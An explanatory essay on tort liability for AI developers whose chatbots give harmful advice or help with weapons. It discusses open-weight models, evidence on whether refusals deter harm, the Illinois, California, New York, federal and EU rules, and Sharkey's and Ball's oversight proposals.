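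These models are very popular. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. The Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba had reportedly passed 700 million by January 2026. These totals don't show how many people use the models, and they greatly exceed that number because one company's servers can download the same model thousands of times.

OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many different models, provides a better measure. Its December 2025 study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that open-weight models handled about a third of the text passing through the service by late 2025. Ordinary users probably rely on these models much less than programmers do, since ChatGPT requires no setup, but someone planning a crime has more reason to set one up.

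The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. If the gap is still similar, someone refused by a leading model may only have to wait a few months for an open-weight model with similar abilities. That delay is still useful if it gives governments and laboratories time to prepare, for example by screening orders for dangerous genetic material.

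### Who could be liable for an open-weight model

If Cole had used an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, Ruth could sue the original developer, the person who modified the model, or a company that hosted it.

The original developer is the most likely to have money, but it would blame the modification. New York's highest court accepted a similar defence in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), where a moulding machine injured a worker after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. The same court held in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of removing a guard. That ruling wouldn't help Ruth, because people who strip a model's safeguards to commit crimes already know the danger.

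A plaintiff would do better to argue that the developer should have made the safeguards harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The resulting models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material, though they could still use it if a user supplied it. Developers of open-weight models can therefore take a precaution that survives release, and liability could give them a reason to do so. Filtering would be harder to apply to guns and drugs, which come up in much ordinary writing.

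The person who modified the model may be the most blameworthy, especially if he advertised it to criminals, but he may also be anonymous, poor or in another country. Williams and colleagues note that those who modify models range from individuals to large corporations, and that some know too little about the original model to identify the risks they create. A firm that retrained a model on medical records and accidentally weakened its refusals might be liable for failing to test it again.

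A company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access would be a much better target for a lawsuit. It can filter answers, keep records and close accounts, much as OpenAI does. A website that only distributes the model's files has a stronger claim to immunity under Section 230, because someone else created them. If Cole ran the model at home, there would be no hosting company to sue.

Foreign developers can also be hard to sue. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts couldn't hear a suit against the British maker of a machine that had injured a worker there, because the company hadn't directed its business at the state. A foreign developer that posts a free model for the whole world could make a similar argument. Even if Ruth won, she would have to find the developer's assets in the United States or persuade a foreign court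 to enforce the judgment.

Williams and colleagues conclude that rules for a model's original developers will need to address later modifications. They consider clarifying how tort law applies to those who modify models, but warn that this may not be enough. Among developers of the open-weight models that worry people most, liability seems likely to influence a large American company such as Meta far more than a foreign developer with no American business.

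### Whether small obstacles stop people

A refusal can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make harm impossible, because some people act on impulse and others will abandon a plan that becomes inconvenient.

The best evidence on whether people turn to alternatives comes from suicide prevention. During the 1960s and 1970s, Britain replaced its poisonous household gas with a much safer kind. Suicides using gas almost disappeared, and total suicides in England and Wales fell by about a third between 1963 and 1975. Other things changed in those years, but the total probably would not have fallen if most people had switched methods.

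Richard Seiden (1978) followed up 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The people who were stopped may have been less determined than those who jumped, so the study probably overstates the effect of intervening. It still contradicts the belief that suicidal people will inevitably find another way.

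Both findings concern physical obstacles, which are harder to get around than a chatbot's refusal, since nobody could restore the old gas supply but a user can open a different chatbot in seconds. The case for small obstacles is strongest for self-harm instructions, because a chatbot that refuses can also direct a suicidal person to help, as ChatGPT is meant to do, and even a short interruption may matter in a crisis.

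When a chatbot refuses to give some kinds of medical advice, turning to another source can prevent an injury. If a chatbot declined to tell Maya how much of one medicine she could take with another, she might ask a pharmacist. This would make her safer unless the source she found was worse than the chatbot.

People who plan attacks usually have time to look for instructions elsewhere. In a 2018 FBI study of 63 active shooters, about three-quarters of those whose planning time investigators could establish had planned for at least a week. A few may lose interest when a chatbot refuses, but someone who spends a week preparing to kill people can easily try two or three other chatbots.

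Drug makers are motivated by profit and adapt when they lose a supplier. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied what happened after the US government shut down two major suppliers of a methamphetamine ingredient in 1995. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions fell by about half. But the price returned to normal within four months, and most of the other effects had faded within 18 months. Instructions are much easier to replace than a large supply of an ingredient, so AI refusals would probably do less to stop established drug makers. They might have more effect on a curious beginner with no supplier or customers.

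Biological weapons are a special case, because even a determined attacker has to complete many difficult steps. Suppose a project has ten independent steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of completing each one with a model's help. His chance of finishing is about 11%. If losing that help reduces his chance at each step to 75%, his chance of finishing falls to about 6%. A modest obstacle at every step would nearly halve the risk of an attack that could kill thousands of people, provided the attacker couldn't get similar help from an open-weight model.

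## Laws and bills that widen or narrow liability

Some recent bills would raise the amount a developer expects to pay for harmful instructions, and others would lower it. A good way to compare them is by what a developer must do to avoid paying, because a company that cares only about money will do no more than that.

### What each rule asks of a developer

Under strict liability, a developer avoids paying only by preventing the harm. Under negligence, it can also avoid paying by taking reasonable care. A safe harbour protects a developer from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as passing an audit. The rule most generous to developers makes them liable only if they intended the harm or were reckless, meaning that they knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

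Suppose a developer has four options, with these invented yearly figures:

| What the developer does | Cost | Harm that still occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety report and nothing else | $1 million | $200 million |
| Meets an industry standard | $20 million | $120 million |
| Takes reasonable care | $50 million | $60 million |
| Adds a new, unproven safeguard as well | $65 million | $35 million |

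Suppose also that courts don't require the unproven safeguard, that the safe harbour covers anyone who meets the industry standard, and that a developer that only publishes a report isn't reckless. The developer picks whichever option costs it least, including damages:

| Rule | Harm left if victims always win | Harm left if victims win 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $35 million | $120 million |
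| Negligence | $60 million | $60 million |
| Negligence with a safe harbour | $120 million | $120 million |
| Shield unless reckless or intentional | $200 million | $200 million |

Strict liability works best when victims always win, because it is the only rule under which a developer benefits from adding the unproven safeguard. When most victims lose, negligence works better, since a careful developer owes nothing. How well the safe harbour works depends on its conditions. If it required reasonable care, it would work as well as negligence and give the developer more certainty. However, only companies that fear lawsuits would try to qualify. In this example, a developer that expected to lose fewer than about one case in ten would not spend $20 million to qualify, so a safe harbour would do little about drug synthesis, where victims rarely sue.

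Liability rules also affect testing and disclosure. Strict liability encourages testing because the developer is liable regardless of fault, so finding a flaw early saves it money. Negligence mostly encourages testing too, for the reasons given earlier. A developer in a safe harbour will run the tests that the conditions require and may run no others. A recklessness shield discourages testing the most, because the developer is liable only if someone proves it knew of the risk. Requiring the developer to publish its results helps only if someone else decides what it has to test.

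### The shield proposed in Illinois

In 2026, Illinois considered a similar shield, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444). It would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" them and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused or "materially enabled" by a frontier model. The model had to have done this either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. Frontier models were those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

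The bill would not have affected any of the suits described earlier. Maya, who followed a chatbot's bad advice about her medicines, could still have sued. So could Ruth, whom Cole injured with a weapon that a chatbot helped him make. The bill would not have covered even a mass shooting if the attacker used ordinary guns.

For the attacks it did cover, the bill would have created a strange incentive, because a developer could owe less for a deadlier attack. Suppose a careless developer's chatbot helps someone make a nerve agent, and each victim's family has a claim worth $2 million. The developer could owe $198 million if the attack killed 99 people but nothing if it killed 100.

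The shield would have removed liability for many disasters that the leading developers could afford to pay for, since they could easily pay $200 million. There is still a respectable argument for limiting liability for catastrophes, because no company could pay for the worst of them.

The conditions were also easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, and the developer could redact trade secrets. The bill set no minimum level of safety. It required the developer to have followed its protocol before releasing the model, but not afterwards, when users could start asking for weapon instructions. A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way.

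Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Weil, who wants liability to be the main means of governing AI, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the defendant's state of mind is typically irrelevant under the law on highly dangerous activities. The bill would therefore have given developers of the most dangerous models more protection than a company that uses explosives.

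### OpenAI's support and its retreat

OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's state government relations, told Munis that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

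In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state rules with national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence about that provision for approval. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports both this testimony and the sponsor's earlier description of the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

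Her explanation is partly believable. OpenAI had long wanted states to accept compliance with other governments' rules, and its global affairs chief wrote to California's governor about this (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). SB 3444 offered this too, since a developer with a suitable protocol could qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a US agency evaluate its models. But OpenAI can hardly have overlooked the protection from liability, which was the main thing the bill gave developers and is the first provision described in the official synopsis.

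The bill never got out of committee. Its official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists four deadlines for committee action. On May 22, the last deadline, the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, where it had started.

### What Illinois, California and New York passed

Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Five senators and no House members voted against it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Springfield Business Journal. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year.

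As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* neither shields developers from liability nor gives victims a new right to sue. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the law, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the penalties apply to, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law also preserves the "rights or remedies" that people already have, so victims can still sue for negligence. Those suits may now be easier to win, because victims can hold the company to its published plan, and the auditor's report may show that the company didn't follow it.

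The auditor checks whether a company follows its own plan, not whether the plan is good, which could tempt developers to promise less. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told the Springfield Business Journal that a company could do everything in its plan and still release something risky. TechNet, an industry group, complained that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards.

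The definition of catastrophic risk covers "expert-level assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of SB 315, excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. The same issue arises in the lawsuits, and OpenAI makes much the same argument about the Florida State University shooting. Under the Act, however, the public source can't be another general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't excuse its chatbot's answer by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot would have given the same one.

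Only attorneys general can enforce Illinois's AI safety law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the last two of which were signed in late 2025. Injured people can't sue under any of the three, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Before SB 53, California had considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in 2024. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* identifies liability for catastrophic harm as SB 1047's most controversial provision.

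These laws therefore add little to the damages a developer expects to pay. They may matter more because they force companies to create documents that plaintiffs can use in ordinary negligence suits. They do not directly address bad dosing advice or instructions that help one person attack another.

### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers in federal court under product liability rules. The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025).

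The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would settle several disputes in the current cases. It defines every AI system as a product, so OpenAI could no longer argue that ChatGPT is a service. A developer could be liable for carelessness in design or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or for a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for a defect would be strict and would cover cases where someone "used or misused" the product in a reasonably foreseeable way. This would help Ruth, because a developer can easily foresee that someone like Cole will ask for help with a weapon.

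Under the bill, if a company broke a safety law, its product would automatically be treated as defective with respect to the risks that law addresses. Complying with the law would count in the company's favour but would not fully protect it, which makes the bill almost the reverse of a safe harbour. The bill would also void contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, and it could end compulsory arbitration.

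Some provisions would require a foreign developer to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. If a court couldn't reach the developer, a company that ran the model could be liable in its place. A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a major modification that it neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Developers of open-weight models might struggle to use this exception because they know that people remove safeguards.

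The bill would not change the most difficult parts of Ruth's case. She would still have to prove that the chatbot's answer caused her injury. Congress also can't remove a First Amendment defence by declaring, as the bill's findings do, that the bill regulates products "without implicating expressive speech".

A House Democrat proposed draft legislation that would make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) and the Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026) would set liability rules for developers and companies that deploy their models.

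The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wrote a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable for catastrophes. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence. Discovery can give victims some of that evidence, but only if their lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss. In a companion bill that applies product liability to the same kind of system, the institute adds that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies, which can do little to test or fix the system.

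### Federal proposals to override state law

Congress could also weaken liability by overriding the state laws on which nearly all the current suits depend. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. But according to a summary cited in *House drops 300-page AI framework draft* (2026), the draft would not displace "common law remedies" or laws of general applicability. The suits against OpenAI could therefore have continued, because negligence and product liability are mostly common law, which judges developed, and consumer-protection statutes apply to every industry.

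The same draft would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A violation that lasted a year could have cost $365 million, compared with at most $3 million under the state laws.

In July, Reps. Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's office presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. ARI objects in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* that it would override state safeguards. The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. For victims, the important question is whether any final version keeps the June draft's protection for common-law claims.

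Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model worth $100 billion to society with an expected catastrophic cost of $10 billion would pass, even if a $1 million safeguard could halve the risk. Under the usual negligence test, a court would ask whether the developer should have bought that safeguard.

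Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. The senators had not yet published any text, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described difficulties ahead.

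A federal duty of care would help victims only if they could sue over a breach, and it might even hurt them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver claimed that her car should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court held that her claim conflicted with a federal rule that let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, even though the statute said that meeting a federal standard did not exempt a company from common-law liability. A developer that followed federal rules on dangerous answers could try to argue that a victim's claim conflicts with those rules.

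President Trump has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. His December 2025 executive order relies on federal funding and enforcement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*. An executive order can't repeal a state's negligence law, so it threatens these lawsuits much less than an act of Congress would.

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union has gone furthest in making it easier to sue developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 rules still apply to older products. Liability is strict, but an injured person must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial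 activity, which could protect a hobbyist who publishes a model but probably not a large company that publishes one to win customers.

Victims also get help proving their case. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

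The broadest presumption covers complex technology. If proving the case would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes that it exists. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would give developers good reasons to test. A company can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence. The defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a developer gains nothing by staying ignorant. Hiding a bad result is also risky, because a developer that refuses to disclose it can lose the case.

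It is still unclear whether the directive covers harmful instructions. Its preamble states that information is not a product and that liability should not extend to the content of files such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's top court held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. One of its columns had misstated how long to apply a home remedy, and a reader who followed it suffered a skin reaction. A developer would compare Maya's chatbot to that column. Maya could reply that the newspaper only carried the advice, whereas the chatbot is itself the product and wrote the advice for her.

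Ruth would gain one clear advantage in Europe. A company can't reduce what it owes a victim because a third party contributed to the injury, so if she proved that a defect helped cause hers, the developer would have to pay her in full and seek Cole's share from him. The presumptions would help her less with causation, because her main difficulty is proving what Cole would have done after a refusal, which has little to do with technical complexity.

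The EU abandoned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission had proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, such as negligence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Under the directive, courts would in some cases have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's output. This would have been of limited help to victims of harmful instructions, because they would still have had to prove that the output caused their injury.

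### Sharkey's case for combining review with lawsuits

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks regulation and product liability work better together. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), she uses medical products as her model. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews the riskiest devices before companies can sell them, and lawsuits can later reveal dangers that the review missed. The agency can then improve its standards, which courts can use to judge companies.

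She argues that AI strengthens the case for lawsuits because a system may change after approval. A review of the original version provides little information about the version a patient uses a year later. She wants the FDA to put more effort into monitoring products after release, and product liability to keep producing information and deterring carelessness in the meantime.

This would suit a medical chatbot like the one Maya used. A reviewer could require accurate answers on a large set of questions about medicines before release. If a kind of mistake the tests missed then injured users, their lawsuits would expose it, and the agency could add it to the tests. Combining required tests with lawsuits also reduces the incentive not to test, because the developer can't release an untested product.

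FDA-style review would be difficult to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, mainly because it has no single intended use. The FDA judges whether a device is safe and effective for a stated purpose, but people ask ChatGPT about all kinds of subjects. No agency could review them all, and a developer might avoid review by denying that its chatbot is a medical product. A narrower review could still cover a few very dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, for which good tests already exist.

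Review can also block the lawsuits that Sharkey values. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a catheter burst in his artery. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue under state law for the device's failure to be safer than the FDA required, because Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements for approved devices. A law on AI could avoid this result by expressly preserving such suits, though after *Geier* its drafters would need to be careful.

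### Ball's case for private certification

Ball would give developers more protection in exchange for more oversight. Under his plan, a government commission licenses private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers who choose to join. A developer that earns certification can't be sued when other people misuse its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. He prefers this to leaving standards to judges and juries, who decide one case at a time after harm has occurred and may have little technical knowledge.

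Under the plan, Maya could probably still sue because she didn't misuse the chatbot. Ruth could not sue a certified developer for ordinary carelessness, however badly Cole had hurt her. But the certifier might prevent more attacks than her lawsuit would, because it could require strong filters from every certified company without having to prove that any particular attacker would have given up.

Ball's plan protects developers in many more cases than SB 3444 does, because his safe harbour has no threshold of 100 victims. But it also requires far more of them, since an outside body would decide what counts as safe and check that they comply. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in 2026 for a voluntary pilot programme of private verification organisations, according to Transformer, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the June draft in Congress also provided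 for such organisations.

Certifiers would have a strong reason to be lenient with their customers. If developers can choose among several certifiers, they may choose the least demanding one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage investments while collecting fees from the banks that sold them. The problem could be worse in AI because there are few leading developers. A certifier with three customers could lose a third of its income by failing one of them.

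Ball anticipates this by having the commission audit the certifiers and allowing it to revoke the licence of any that ignored its customers' violations. That is a real deterrent, but a government might be reluctant to use it because doing so could remove protection from several of the world's largest companies at once. The commission would also need to find out that a certifier had been lax. Lawsuits are one of the main ways to uncover such facts, and Ball's safe harbour would stop many lawsuits before discovery.
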